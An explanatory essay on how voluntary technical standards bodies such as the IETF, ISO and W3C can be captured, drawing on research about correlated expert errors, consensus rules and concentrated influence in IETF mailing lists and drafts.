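# How voluntary technical standards avoid capture by a small, connected group of experts

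## What are voluntary standards, and what does it mean to capture one?

A technical standard is a document that specifies how to make, measure or do something, so that people who have never met can produce things that work together. For example, a bolt from one factory fits a nut from another because both factories cut their screw threads to the same shape and spacing. Engineers had to arrange this. *The Role of Firms in Industrial Standards Setting*, Yates and Murphy's history of how such work came to be organised, reports that Joseph Whitworth worked on a common thread in Britain in 1841 and William Sellers on an American one in 1863.

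Most industrial standards are voluntary, meaning nobody has to follow them unless a law, a contract or the market makes it necessary. Private standards bodies write them through committees made up mainly of engineers, many of whom work for companies that the standards will affect. This arrangement dates from the end of the nineteenth century, and people have worried for nearly as long that a well-connected few will write a standard to suit their employers or one another.

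The internet's main standards body, the IETF, does not try to mandate its standards or police their use. *A Mission Statement for the IETF* (Alvestrand, 2004) presents a standard as guidance for anyone who wants to do a certain thing: "this is the description of how to do it". Companies follow such standards mostly because a product that does not work with other people's products is hard to sell. Large buyers add pressure. The War Office, the Admiralty and the India Office were among the biggest customers for steel and machinery when British engineering societies set up a joint standards committee in 1901. They helped pay for the committee and proposed further subjects for it to standardize.

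Voluntary standards sometimes gain legal force, and can then bind people who had no part in writing them. The Franklin Institute, a society of scientists and engineers in Philadelphia, published guidelines for steam boilers in 1836, and they became legal regulations in 1852. In finance, Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz (2023), in *Global Governance and Politics*, describe benchmarks that began as suggestions from like-minded financiers and soon became either impossible to ignore or part of national law. In the European Union, a product that follows a "harmonised" standard, one written at the European Commission's request, is presumed to comply with EU law, and this now applies to AI systems too.

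### The bodies that write standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), founded in 1986, specifies the protocols that carry data across the internet. It has no members. Anyone may join a working group, which drafts a particular standard, by signing up to its public mailing list, where all the official work takes place. By the IETF's own count, more than 7,000 people a year write a document, join a discussion or attend a meeting. The rules require them to take part as individuals, but some are still paid by their employers to be there. Groups decide by "rough consensus" rather than by voting. A group may proceed once it has addressed every objection, even if some objectors remain unsatisfied.

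The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are national bodies, one for each country. These bodies nominate experts to working groups, comment on drafts and vote. ISO shares a rulebook with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical technology. Under the current edition (ISO/IEC, 2026), a final draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count. A company has no vote, so it works through its national body, or through several if it has staff in several countries.

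Tim Berners-Lee founded the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) in 1994 to develop standards for the web. It had 335 member organisations in January 2026, and most of its revenue comes from their dues, according to W3C's *Who we are*. The dues depend on a member's type, revenue and location. W3C's *Membership Fees* gives examples for April 2026, including $1,905 a year for a small company in India, $7,900 for an American non-profit and €59,500 for a large company in France. W3C has no membership for individuals, but some people whose employers are not members take part in a group as "invited experts", with the approval of its chair and a staff contact.

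Small private boards of professionals, appointed by trustees, write accounting standards. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) in the United States has seven full-time members, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Hillary Salo Tapped as Next FASB Chair*. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) is shrinking from 14 members to 10. Their standards are only partly voluntary, because public authorities require many companies to use them. The American securities regulator, the SEC (2003), recognises FASB's standards as "generally accepted", so companies that sell shares to the American public ordinarily have to use them. More than 140 jurisdictions require companies to apply the IASB's standards, according to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the IFRS Foundation, the non-profit organisation that runs the board.

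### What consensus means

Outside accounting, these bodies aim for consensus, which ISO/IEC formally define as "general agreement" in which no "sustained opposition to substantial issues" remains from "any important part of the concerned interests". Consensus need not mean unanimity, but the process must try to weigh the views of everyone involved and reconcile conflicting arguments.

Under the 2026 rules, the committee's leadership decides case by case who counts as an important part of the concerned interests. An objector has to state the objection at a minuted meeting and maintain it. If the leaders judge that no important interest stands behind the objection, they record it and continue with the draft. If they judge that one does, they must try in good faith to resolve the objection, but they need not succeed, because sustained opposition is not a veto. The objector may appeal. If there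 is doubt about consensus on a revised draft, a two-thirds vote of the participating members may be enough to move it forward.

These rules deal with who objects and how persistently, not with whether the objection is correct. A trade association may well qualify as an important interest even if it is wrong about a hazard, while a lone engineer who correctly identifies the hazard gets only a hearing and a mention in the minutes.

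### Three routes to capture

A standard is captured when it persistently favours the interests or shared assumptions of one group at the expense of those it should serve. This seldom involves bribery. In *Industry, Regulatory Capture and Transnational Standard Setting* (2017), Berman points out that capture in standard setting often happens legally, through one-sided information given while people are still deciding. She distinguishes capture through representation from capture through information.

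Representation depends on money and numbers. Incumbents are established companies or agencies whose products or practices a standard could favour or burden, and they can send more representatives than anyone else. Berman gives the example of the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the intergovernmental body for food standards. Any non-governmental organisation may apply to observe its work, but industry groups far outnumber consumer groups. Codex debated the labelling of genetically modified food for twenty years, and most of the opposition to labels reflected the interests of the biotechnology and food industries.

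An older dispute shows that attending a committee's meetings can matter as much as having a seat on it. Around 1900, an American committee drew up specifications for steel, including the rails that steel companies made and railways bought. Critics called the result a "Manufacturers' Specification" and said it was too lenient. The chairman, a consulting engineer named William Webster, had added many steel makers to the committee. In the record that Yates and Murphy quote, he replied that the steel makers came to the meetings and that the other engineers had been too busy. Attending takes time and travel, and the companies with the most at stake are usually the most willing to make the effort.

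A group can capture a standard by controlling the expertise needed to judge it, and equal numbers on each side are then not much help. Berman argues that as a subject grows more complex, regulators depend more on what companies tell them, and standards drift towards what the companies prefer. After the swine flu pandemic, critics of the World Health Organization alleged that drug companies had funded key scientists in its pandemic planning, that those companies stood to gain from the guidance the scientists were drafting, and that the organisation had not published the conflict of interest. The allegation does not show that the guidance was wrong, but an outsider who wanted to check it would probably have had to ask people from the same small field.

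A third route to capture is a shared outlook, which requires no self-interest. People who trained in the same departments, worked for the same employers or depend on the same funders tend to take the same things for granted, and they can make the same mistake in good faith. A committee of such people therefore has fewer independent judgements than members. Delimatsis and colleagues make a similar point when they warn that professional associations risk capture "from within" because the interests inside them are well organised and homogeneous.

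FASB may be an example of capture. According to the SEC Historical Society, 18 of its 43 members up to mid-2012, and all but one of its chairmen, had come directly from public accounting firms. Thomson Reuters' *FASB Chair Hopefuls Face a Conflicts Test Tougher Than Congress* describes conflict-of-interest rules that steer members away from shares in individual companies and towards diversified funds. These rules address members' investments but can do little about habits of thought formed during a career in auditing. Still, the other 25 members came from elsewhere, and people who share a background don't necessarily make the same mistakes.

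### Why industry has to be in the room

Keeping companies off the committees would seem to close the first two routes to capture. American electrical engineers argued over this in 1898, when their institute met to discuss standards for generators, motors and transformers. Cary Hutchinson, a professor at MIT, wanted no manufacturers on the committee because they would favour their own firms. He thought the committee could consider their views without giving them seats. Arthur Kennelly, a consulting engineer, thought that a committee on how to make apparatus, with none of its makers present, was "something like playing Hamlet with Hamlet left out". Charles Steinmetz of General Electric thought the institute should choose people of such standing that nobody could doubt their impartiality.

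The institute ended up with two professors, two men from General Electric and two engineers from power companies that bought the equipment. The professors, Hutchinson and Francis Crocker, held the neutral seats, but Crocker was not entirely neutral because he had co-founded a company that made dynamos.

Kennelly's side had practical arguments that still hold. Manufacturers know what a factory can make and what tends to break. They also decide whether anyone will use the standard. At the IEC's founding meeting in 1906, the British delegate, Colonel Crompton, reported from experience in England that no standardisation could succeed without the manufacturers' cooperation. In a modern version of the argument, Berman says that regulators find it hard to keep up with complex products that change quickly.

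A successful voluntary standard nearly always suits the industry to some degree, because the industry would otherwise have ignored it. The standard is captured only if it leaves someone it should serve worse off. A common screw thread benefits bolt makers, but nobody would call it captured, because it also benefits the people who use bolts.

### What would count as evidence

A list of who attended and who profited can show that a group had the opportunity and motive to capture a standard, but not that it did so. A stronger case would start with a text that departs from the technical evidence in a way that favours one group. It would identify how that group could have caused the departure, and show who was worse off and that the bias remained after someone had pointed it out. Comparisons also help, for instance with a body of different members that faced the same question. Where the suspected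 cause is a shared outlook, there may be no beneficiary, and the evidence has to come from repeated errors in the same direction when later events test the standard.

Few cases meet all of these conditions. One of the better examples in Berman's essay is the International Conference on Harmonization, in which drug regulators from the United States, the European Union and Japan wrote standards together with associations of companies that make patented drugs. The standards were meant for approving new medicines, but regulators came to apply them to generic copies as well. Berman reports that experts agree this is unnecessary and has no scientific justification. The cost falls on generic manufacturers, who had no part in writing the standards and were still far from equal status after a reform in 2015. The case is weaker as an example of capture because the bias may come from how regulators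 extended the standards to generics, rather than from how the committee drafted them.

The dispute over steel rails is even weaker evidence of capture. The committee's membership was lopsided, and its critics thought the specification lenient, but Webster disagreed. Settling the matter would have required knowing how often rails made to the specification broke.

### Agreed and calibrated

Failure records can show whether a standard's safety claim is accurate, which a vote cannot do. Suppose a committee writes a standard for steam boilers and states that a boiler built to it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of bursting in any year. Manufacturers, buyers, insurers and professors all approve. Owners then run 50,000 of these boilers for a year. If the claim is right, about five should burst, but forty do. The standard understated the risk by a factor of eight, even though every group had approved it.

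Suppose instead that the committee had argued for months and a bare majority had settled on a risk of 1 in 1,250. Fewer people would have agreed with that figure, but it would have matched what happened. A standard is calibrated when the risks it states or implies match how often the events later occur. An overly cautious standard is also miscalibrated. If the committee had put the risk at 1 in 100, owners would have expected 500 explosions and perhaps paid for precautions they did not need.

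Many screw thread shapes would work if everyone used the same one, so agreement is most of what makes a thread standard good. The pressure that a boiler plate can bear does not depend on how a committee votes, and the Franklin Institute investigated the causes of riverboat explosions before it published its guidelines. A safety standard usually includes units and test methods, which mainly need to be the same for everyone, and limits, which need to be right. One committee settles both by the same consensus procedure.

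## Why can honest experts agree and still be wrong?

A committee that sets a pressure limit for boilers is estimating how much pressure they can safely hold, and agreement among its members is evidence that the estimate is right. That evidence is stronger when the members reached their views independently. If ten engineers each tested different boilers and arrived at the same limit, we have good reason to trust it, but if they all learned the limit from one textbook, their agreement is little better evidence than the textbook alone.

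### How many independent experts is a committee worth?

Suppose n experts each estimate how often a boiler will burst, and the committee averages their estimates. Each expert's errors average zero over many questions and have the same variance, σ², which measures how large the errors tend to be. If the experts' errors are independent, high and low ones partly cancel, and the variance of the average is σ²/n.

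Experts who share training or data tend to err together. Let ρ be the correlation between any two experts' errors. At 0, one expert's error reveals nothing about another's, and at 1 they always make the same mistake. To find the variance of the average, add up n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², then divide by n²:

variance of the average = σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

A panel of m independent experts would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of experts, which is how many fully independent judgements the committee is worth:

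effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.3, 20 experts are equivalent to 20/6.7, or about 3.0, independent experts, and 100 are equivalent to 100/30.7, or about 3.3. As n grows, this effective number approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) reaches the same limit for experts who give probabilities.

| Experts on the committee | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
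|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Ceiling (1/ρ) | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

The ceiling exists because each expert's error has a shared part, with variance ρσ², and a personal part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging shrinks only the personal part, so adding similar people helps little. At ρ = 0.3, a 21st expert who resembles the first twenty raises the effective number by about 0.015. A 21st expert whose errors are independent of theirs raises it by 1 if the committee gives her opinion about a quarter of the weight. Weighting all 21 opinions equally loses most of that gain, raising the effective number by only 0.28.

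The formula assumes that all experts are equally accurate, all pairs are equally correlated and all opinions count equally. Real committees break these assumptions, and they bargain over a text instead of averaging numbers. The formula also leaves out constant bias. If everyone in a field habitually underestimates a risk, the average will be too low however many experts the committee consults. The value of 0.3 is only an illustration, since measuring ρ requires a long series of questions with known answers, which standards committees seldom have.

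Researchers can measure how strongly errors are correlated among AI models, which answer thousands of such questions. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automated product labelling, used a panel of 21 AI judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.36, making the panel equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 between judges built on the same family of models and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding another judge from a family already on the panel helped little. The panel still did better than any single judge. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the first five judges were equivalent to 1.96 independent votes, and the other four added only 0.22. The best single judge beat the whole panel on two of the three sets of questions. Engineers may be more or less alike than AI models, so these figures don't carry over to a standards committee,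 but correlated errors reduce the number of independent votes on a committee in the same way.

Correlation also makes unanimity much weaker evidence. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If they err independently, all 14 are wrong on about one question in 20 million. The simulation then correlates the hidden scores that determine whether each adviser is right. At a correlation of 0.2, the whole panel is wrong on about one question in 2,000, and at 0.5 on about one in 67. Outsiders also see less disagreement that could alert them to a problem. Independent panels have at least two advisers on each side for about 95% of questions, compared with 63% at a correlation of 0.5.

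### Settling too soon

The correlation is a given in the formula, but people can create it by working together. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) argues that as scientists grow closer, they feel more certain but their findings become less likely to replicate. It also accepts that scientists cannot trust one another's results without working together.

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman showed how researchers who report honestly and reason correctly could still agree on a wrong answer. In one example, four medical researchers compare a new treatment with an old one they already understand well. They put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. The two with estimates above 0.5 try the new one. The other two stay with the old treatment, which teaches them nothing about the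 new one.

Suppose that the new treatment really is better, but both trials come out slightly against it. Each such result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so the chance of getting both is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. The four researchers share their results and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and even the most optimistic researcher's confidence in the new treatment drops from 0.66 to 0.46. All four now use the old treatment, so they get no new evidence about the new one and never discover their mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had not heard about her colleague's trial, her confidence would have dropped only to 0.56, and she would have run another trial.

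Zollman then simulated larger groups in three kinds of network. In a cycle, each researcher sees only the results of two neighbours. A wheel is a cycle with one researcher connected to everyone, and in a complete network everyone sees all the results. Over 10,000 runs for each network and group size, the cycle settled on the better option most often and the complete network least often, though the complete network was much faster. A run of bad luck with the better option discourages everyone in a complete network at once, but in a cycle only the neighbours see those results, so researchers elsewhere keep testing it.

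Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran Zollman's model with a much wider range of settings and found that the cycle's advantage over the complete network usually disappeared. Zollman had compared options with success rates of 50% and 50.1%. With ten researchers running 1,000 trials each per round, the advantage was under two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time, and it was gone at 52.5%. Most of the advantage also disappeared in larger groups, even with Zollman's success rates. With 100 researchers, the complete network found the better option in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average, while the cycle found it in 100% of runs and took 1,977 rounds.

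Sparse networks have an advantage only when there are few researchers, small samples and nearly equal options. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues see better remedies than limiting communication. Some researchers could keep testing the less popular option, or the group could require a minimum amount of data before it settles on one. They also cite work by Holman and Bruner, which found that well-connected networks did better when some participants only wanted to sway the rest. This matters for standards bodies because some participants may be there to defend a product.

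Zollman's effect probably does not appear for a common product with plenty of failure data, but it may for a new or rare hazard. Boiler risks of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,250 a year differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and a few experts with a handful of explosions to study could easily confuse them. The comparison with the model is loose, however, because an abandoned treatment produces no more evidence, while boilers built to a mistaken standard produce more each time one bursts.

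### Seeing one another's estimates

Experiments on people test more directly whether it helps to know what others think. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, recruited 144 students in Zurich and put them in 12 groups of 12. Each group answered six factual questions about Switzerland, such as how many murders the police had registered in 2006. The students gave five estimates for each question and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds, they learned nothing about the others' answers for two of the questions, saw the group's average for another two, and saw every member's estimates for the remaining two.

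The students' first guesses were widely scattered, but averaging the logarithms of the guesses, which limits the effect of a few very large ones, gave fairly accurate results. On the murder question, this kind of average was 174 and the ordinary average was 838, while the true number was 198.

In an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, students' estimates converged once they could see other answers, but the group's average did not become significantly more accurate. The correct answer also tended to lie nearer the edge of the range of estimates. The researchers scored its position from 0 (outside all 12 estimates) to 6 (between the middle two), and seeing other answers lowered the score by about one point. These students nevertheless became more confident than those who had answered alone.

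The confidence was partly justified, because the typical student had improved by moving towards the average. A group's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. If the variance falls and the group's error stays the same, the members' average squared error must have fallen too. But outsiders who consult the group are misled if they take a narrow range of answers as a sign of accuracy, and readers of a published standard are in much the same position.

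*The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) reports an experiment in which people estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal. They were randomly assigned to a decentralised network, in which everyone had similar influence, a centralised network, or a control group with no exchange. Exchange in decentralised networks reliably improved the group's estimate, while centralised networks made it less accurate, according to Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?* Influence can improve an average if the people with the best first estimates change them least, because the others' estimates then move towards theirs, but a dominant member can pull everyone towards one person's error.

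A later reanalysis suggests that whether decentralised influence helps depends on the question. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) combined four experiments with 2,885 participants. Decentralised influence led to smaller errors than centralised influence when the first estimates were spread fairly evenly around a centre. Centralised influence did better when a few people had guessed far too high, because the single influential person was unlikely to be one of them and so reduced their effect on the average.

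These experiments suggest finding out who influences whom, as researchers have done for the IETF, and recording what people think before they confer. They do not support a general rule that experts should work in isolation. They also leave out much of what happens in a committee. The students in Zurich saw only numbers, whereas engineers can explain their evidence to one another, and can also defer to a senior colleague or a large customer.

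### Letting a proposal pass

The students at least came to believe similar things. A committee can record agreement even when its members believe different things, because under a consensus rule a proposal passes if nobody blocks it. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) models a group whose members can support a proposal, stand aside or veto it. Members support it openly if they gain more from doing so than they lose by taking a public position. They veto it only if they gain more from blocking it than they lose in future cooperation. Otherwise they stand aside.

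When members stand aside, the minutes look the same whatever their reasons. One member may mildly favour the proposal but see no point in speaking up, another may dislike it but gain nothing from a veto, and a third may badly want to block it but need the others' goodwill next year. The proposer may also have weakened the text beforehand to avoid a veto, which the minutes would not show.

The model rates a proposal's strength, meaning how much it demands, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each member will block anything above a certain level, and the lowest of these levels is the strongest proposal that can pass. If nine members would accept 0.9 but a tenth would veto anything above 0.2, nothing above 0.2 can pass. If all ten disliked the proposal but would tolerate 0.5, then 0.5 could pass. One determined opponent can therefore hold the group back more than ten reluctant ones. When the proposal is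 a safety limit, the group may agree on a number that no member would have given as their best estimate.

van Elteren and Kleshnina use the term "apparent consensus" for a decision that passes while at least one member stands aside without endorsing it. Incomplete records can still put bounds on how common this is. Let M be the number of decisions that passed, D the number with a documented stand-aside, and E the number that every member demonstrably supported. The share of apparent consensus must lie between D/M and 1 − E/M.

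Suppose a committee passed 50 decisions. Records show that someone stood aside in 10 and that everyone supported 15, but nobody knows what happened in the other 25. The share of decisions with a stand-aside could be anywhere from 20% (10/50), if everyone supported all 25, to 70% (35/50), if someone stood aside in each. If the minutes recorded only that the decisions passed, the share could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

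The same study examines the yearly meetings of the Antarctic Treaty countries, where any state with decision-making rights can block a measure. Of the 366 proposals submitted between 1991 and 2025, the states adopted 80% of revisions to existing arrangements (220 of 276) at the meeting where they were submitted, but only 38% of proposals for something new. The 42-percentage-point gap shrinks to 28 after adjusting for the period, the subject and the proposal's route through the agenda.

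Delay explains part of the gap between revisions and new proposals. Among proposals that sought a formal measure and had a known outcome, 97% of revisions and 83% of new proposals succeeded within two meetings. Many revisions were also scheduled reviews, which are easier to pass than a new commitment. The researchers found these patterns after seeing the records, so the data illustrate the model but do not test it.

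In 2022, all but one member of the treaty's environmental committee supported special protection for emperor penguins, but the committee could not recommend it. In 2025, China, which still opposed that protection, co-proposed a revised management plan for a single penguin colony, and the plan passed.

Standards committees resemble these meetings in some ways. Their members expect to deal with one another for years, objecting can damage goodwill, and staying silent helps a draft pass. The preference for revisions could also affect safety, since a committee might keep updating an old test long after a new hazard had made it inadequate.

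The main difference from treaty negotiations is that an objector at ISO or the IETF has no veto. The least willing member of a standards committee therefore has less power than a state negotiating a treaty, unless that member is a manufacturer whose refusal to use the standard would make the standard pointless. ISO ballots also record abstentions, so an outsider can identify some of the members that abstained. But a national body's vote in favour does not show how many of its experts agreed.

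## How concentrated is influence in bodies that anyone may join?

Anyone with an email address can join an IETF working group, so neither fees nor a fixed number of seats can explain why some participants have more influence than others. Researchers have used the IETF's public archives of mailing lists and drafts to work out who replies to whom and whose proposals succeed. They have found that a small core of participants does much of the talking and writing. It is harder to tell whether these people succeed because of who they are or because they write better proposals, but an administrative shortcut in the early 2000s happened to provide some evidence.

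### Who replies to whom

*The Web We Weave* (Khare, Karan and colleagues, 2022) covers 2.1 million emails that about 45,000 people sent to the IETF's public lists between 2000 and 2019. Its reply graph links two people if either replied to the other on any list, and it includes about 22,000 people. Roughly 80% of them exchanged emails with fewer than 15 others in a five-year period, while 5–10% did so with more than 40.

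The researchers ranked participants by betweenness centrality, which measures how often a person lies on the shortest route between two others. For each pair of other people, s and t, find the shortest chains of replies that connect them, and work out what fraction of those chains pass through the person, v. Adding up the fractions over all pairs gives the score:

betweenness of v = Σ (shortest paths between s and t through v) / (all shortest paths between s and t)

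Suppose four engineers have each exchanged emails with Ana but never with one another. The shortest chain between each of the six pairs of engineers runs through Ana, so she scores 6 and the others score 0. If two of them start writing to each other directly, her score drops to 5. If all five people write to one another, everyone scores 0, however many emails Ana sends. A high score therefore means that someone links people who would otherwise be further apart, but it doesn't show that she persuades them.

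The most central 10% of participants sent 43.75% of the emails, seven times as many per person as everyone else. This partly reflects how centrality is measured, because people who write more tend to get more replies and so more connections. But the top 10% also wrote between 32% and 42% of all drafts each year in the 2010s. Of the people who became working group chairs, 87.5% had been in the top 20% for centrality the year before. Chairs judge whether a group has reached rough consensus, so these appointments give formal authority to people who were already well connected.

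Many leading authors also share an employer. Khare and colleagues ranked authors by their centrality in a second network, which links people who have co-written a draft. Of the 915 authors in the top 20% for 2015–2019, 253 worked for Cisco, Huawei, Ericsson or Juniper. These companies compete to sell network equipment, so their engineers are unlikely to act as a bloc. But the engineers may have similar views of how networks work and what customers need, which would make them more likely to make the same mistakes.

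### Is the core closing?

In some ways, the IETF has come to depend less on its core. In 2000–2004, removing the most central 5% of people would have shrunk the largest connected part of the reply graph by more than half. By 2015–2019, the same reduction would have required removing about 15%. The number of drafts with authors from more than one organisation also rose between the two periods, from 772 to 3,083.

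Newcomers now need more years of participation to reach the core, the top 10%, than they once did, and people who reach it stay for at least six or seven years on average. Khare and colleagues leave open whether this reflects healthy experience or a group that is hard to break into.

Influence in the IETF looks more concentrated when participants are counted by employer. The IETF publishes its finished documents, including its standards, as RFCs. *Internet Fragmentation, Political Structuring, and Organizational Concentration in Transnational Engineering Networks* (Weyrauch and Winzen, 2021) examines who wrote RFCs over about fifty years. Six companies supplied about a quarter of the authors in the early 1990s and more than 35% in 2018. The gap between the most central participants and the typical one also widened as the network grew.

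The rise in the six companies' share may be somewhat exaggerated, because Weyrauch and Winzen chose the companies that had supplied the most authors over the whole period. Most authors are recent, so this method favours companies that were large in recent years. The two studies are compatible. For example, if a Cisco engineer leaves and two colleagues take over her work, the network depends less on any one person but just as much on Cisco.

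### Do central people get their way?

A draft normally needs a working group to adopt it before it can become an IETF standard, and most never get that far. Khare and colleagues tested how well facts about the authors predicted adoption across 11,632 drafts, 17% of which were successful. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen adopted draft higher than a randomly chosen unadopted one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

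| What the model knew | AUC |
|---|---|
| Authors' centrality | 0.655 |
| Share of authors in the top 10% and top 20% | 0.663 |
| Everything except the text of emails | 0.692 |
| Everything, including the text of emails | 0.744 |

A model that uses only the authors' centrality ranks the wrong draft first about a third of the time. Connections help predict success, but many well-connected people fail and some outsiders succeed.

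Influence may not explain even this modest link. Central participants tend to have been involved longer, so they may write better drafts or know what a group wants. Khare and colleagues conclude that influential authors increase a draft's chances, but their data cannot rule out these other explanations. A better test would show readers the same draft under different authors' names.

### When the names went missing

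The IETF's clerks nearly ran that test by accident. They emailed each new draft's title, authors and abstract to a public list. As submissions grew quickly around 2000, the clerks began replacing some authors' names with "et al." They did this mostly when they were busy, especially just before the IETF's three yearly meetings, and the choice seems to have had little to do with who the authors were. The full list of names still appeared on the front page of the draft.

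Simcoe and Waguespack (2009), in *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, used the omission of some authors' names from draft announcements to measure how much names matter. They counted authors as high-status if they had ever chaired a working group. The simplest comparison is in an earlier version of the study, by Simcoe, Waguespack and Fleming (2008), and covers drafts with two or three authors, including a former or current chair who was not listed first. The IETF published 13% of these drafts when the announcement named the chair and 4% when it did not. For drafts without a chair, the rate was 5–6% whether or not the announcement omitted names. However, announcements left out a chair's name in only 54 cases.

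The 2009 version covers 3,719 drafts that people submitted on their own initiative, including 127 with a hidden chair. A simple before-and-after comparison could mislead here, because drafts from the rush before a meeting may be less polished or get fewer readers. Simcoe and Waguespack therefore subtracted the drop they saw when "et al." hid the names of ordinary authors. Their simplest model implies these publication rates:

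| | Names shown | Names hidden | Drop (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chair among the authors | 15.6% | 3.9% | 11.7 |
| No chair among the authors | 5.5% | 0.4% | 5.1 |

Drafts lost 6.6 points more when a chair's name was hidden than when an ordinary name was hidden. With all names shown, drafts by chairs had a 10.1-point advantage, so the name itself explains about two-thirds of that advantage. The final version of the study, *Status, Quality, and Attention* (2011), raises this share to as much as three-quarters.

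Readers were probably responding to an author's record more than to the title of chair. When Simcoe and Waguespack also accounted for how many RFCs each author had published, hiding a well-published author's name still hurt a draft, but hiding a chair's name made almost no further difference. Chairs tend to have published a lot, so the data cannot fully separate the two effects.

Only working groups can produce the IETF's formal standards, so this result does not directly concern them. Individual submissions become other kinds of RFC, such as descriptions of experiments or lessons from practice. The researchers also examined 1,326 drafts that working groups had already taken on, often after commissioning them. The IETF published 47% of these, compared with 7% of individual submissions. Drafts with a chair among the authors were again published more often, but hiding the chair's name had no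 measurable effect.

The second finding is uncertain because the estimated effect for working group drafts, though close to zero, had a standard error of 8 percentage points. The data are compatible with anything from a 16-point loss to a 16-point gain, a range that includes the 6.6-point loss for individual drafts. Names may matter less once a group has committed itself to a draft, but this sample was too small to show that they don't matter at all.

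### Too much to read

Simcoe and Waguespack attribute the pattern to a shortage of attention. The IETF was receiving about 80 new or revised drafts a week, with an average length of 23 pages. That came to more than 1,800 pages a week, too many for anyone to read, so people used familiar names as a quick way to choose. A working group that has commissioned a draft will read it regardless of who wrote it.

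Their data on email discussions and revisions support this. The average individual draft came up on 1.4 mailing lists. A draft with a chair among its authors came up on about 0.7 more, but that difference shrank by about 0.5 when the announcement left out the chair's name. Chairs' drafts also went through more revisions, and most of that difference disappeared when the name was left out. The number of replies followed the same pattern, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out chance.

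These small differences can compound. A draft that gets comments can improve, and an improved draft is more likely to attract supporters. Authors who hear nothing may give up. The IETF rarely rejects an individual draft outright, but removes it from the list of current drafts if nobody revises it within six months. A good proposal from an unknown engineer can therefore lapse without anyone having decided that it was bad.

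### Is a familiar name a good guide?

Favouring known authors might be sensible if they write better drafts. To check this, Simcoe and Waguespack applied the economist Gary Becker's test for discrimination. If reviewers let weak drafts through because a chair wrote them, the chairs' published documents should be worse on average than other people's. The researchers used citations to measure the quality of 479 individual submissions that became RFCs.

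Later RFCs cited the chairs' documents more often, while citations from patents showed no clear difference. The results for citations from academic articles were mixed, and the chairs' documents were cited less in one version of the analysis. Simcoe and Waguespack tentatively conclude that an author's name is informative about quality and that chairs were not held to a lower standard.

There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. IETF participants write the later RFCs, so their citations may reflect the same deference that helped the drafts get published. The test also compares average documents, although a lower bar for chairs would show up mainly in drafts that barely got through. If a chair's name draws more comments and these improve the draft, the name is partly a cause of the draft's quality and not just a sign of it. The test also leaves out good drafts that failed because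 nobody read them.

Even an accurate shortcut can be a problem when everyone uses the same one. If a hundred engineers each choose what to read by looking for the same twenty trusted names, they will all read the same drafts. Each choice is reasonable, but the group examines far fewer ideas than a hundred readers could. For a safety standard, the neglected drafts might include the only one that describes a new hazard. Assigning someone to read every serious proposal would probably help more than hiding the names, which readers could look up anyway.

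### Who takes part in the W3C?

*How Well Woven is the Web?*, a slide presentation, uses more recent data that also cover the W3C. It combines records of 136,303 participants in the two bodies from 2004 to 2023. The combined community has been shrinking and producing fewer documents, though participation in the W3C has risen in recent years. The few people active in both bodies send about 20% of the W3C's messages but write only about 5% of its documents, so the two bodies do not seem to have the same core of authors.

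Some of the same companies are prominent in both the IETF and the W3C. Google, Microsoft, Huawei and China Mobile are among the ten main employers of leading IETF authors, and each has at least 20 representatives in the W3C's largest groups. The W3C figures come from *Who shapes Web standards?* (Xavier, Rocha and Cortiz, 2025), which counted the people each organisation had in W3C groups as of July 2024. Google had the most, with 693 representatives. That was 7.8% of the total and three times as many as Microsoft, which came second. Large enterprises supplied 69% of the representatives of member organisations. Organisations headquartered in the United States supplied 66%, and Chinese organisations were second with about 8%.

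The W3C allows a rough comparison of open and restricted participation, because anyone may join some of its groups while others admit only members, staff and invited experts. In the restricted groups, 20 of 397 organisations supplied half of all representatives. Xavier and colleagues also calculated a Gini index of 0.68 for the restricted groups and 0.44 for the open ones. The index is 0 when every organisation has the same number of representatives and approaches 1 when one organisation has nearly all of them.

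Membership fees may select for large organisations and for those most eager to influence standards. If so, free entry spreads participation more widely. But only working groups, which are restricted, can issue W3C standards. The open groups develop ideas that a working group may or may not take up.

Xavier and colleagues also found that most organisations concentrate on one of the W3C's many separate subjects, so the overall totals can mislead. Of the 266 organisations with people in the largest groups, 91% had placed more than half of those people in a single subject area. A small organisation can therefore have a great deal of influence in a group on, say, spatial data, even if Google has a far larger presence across the W3C as a whole.

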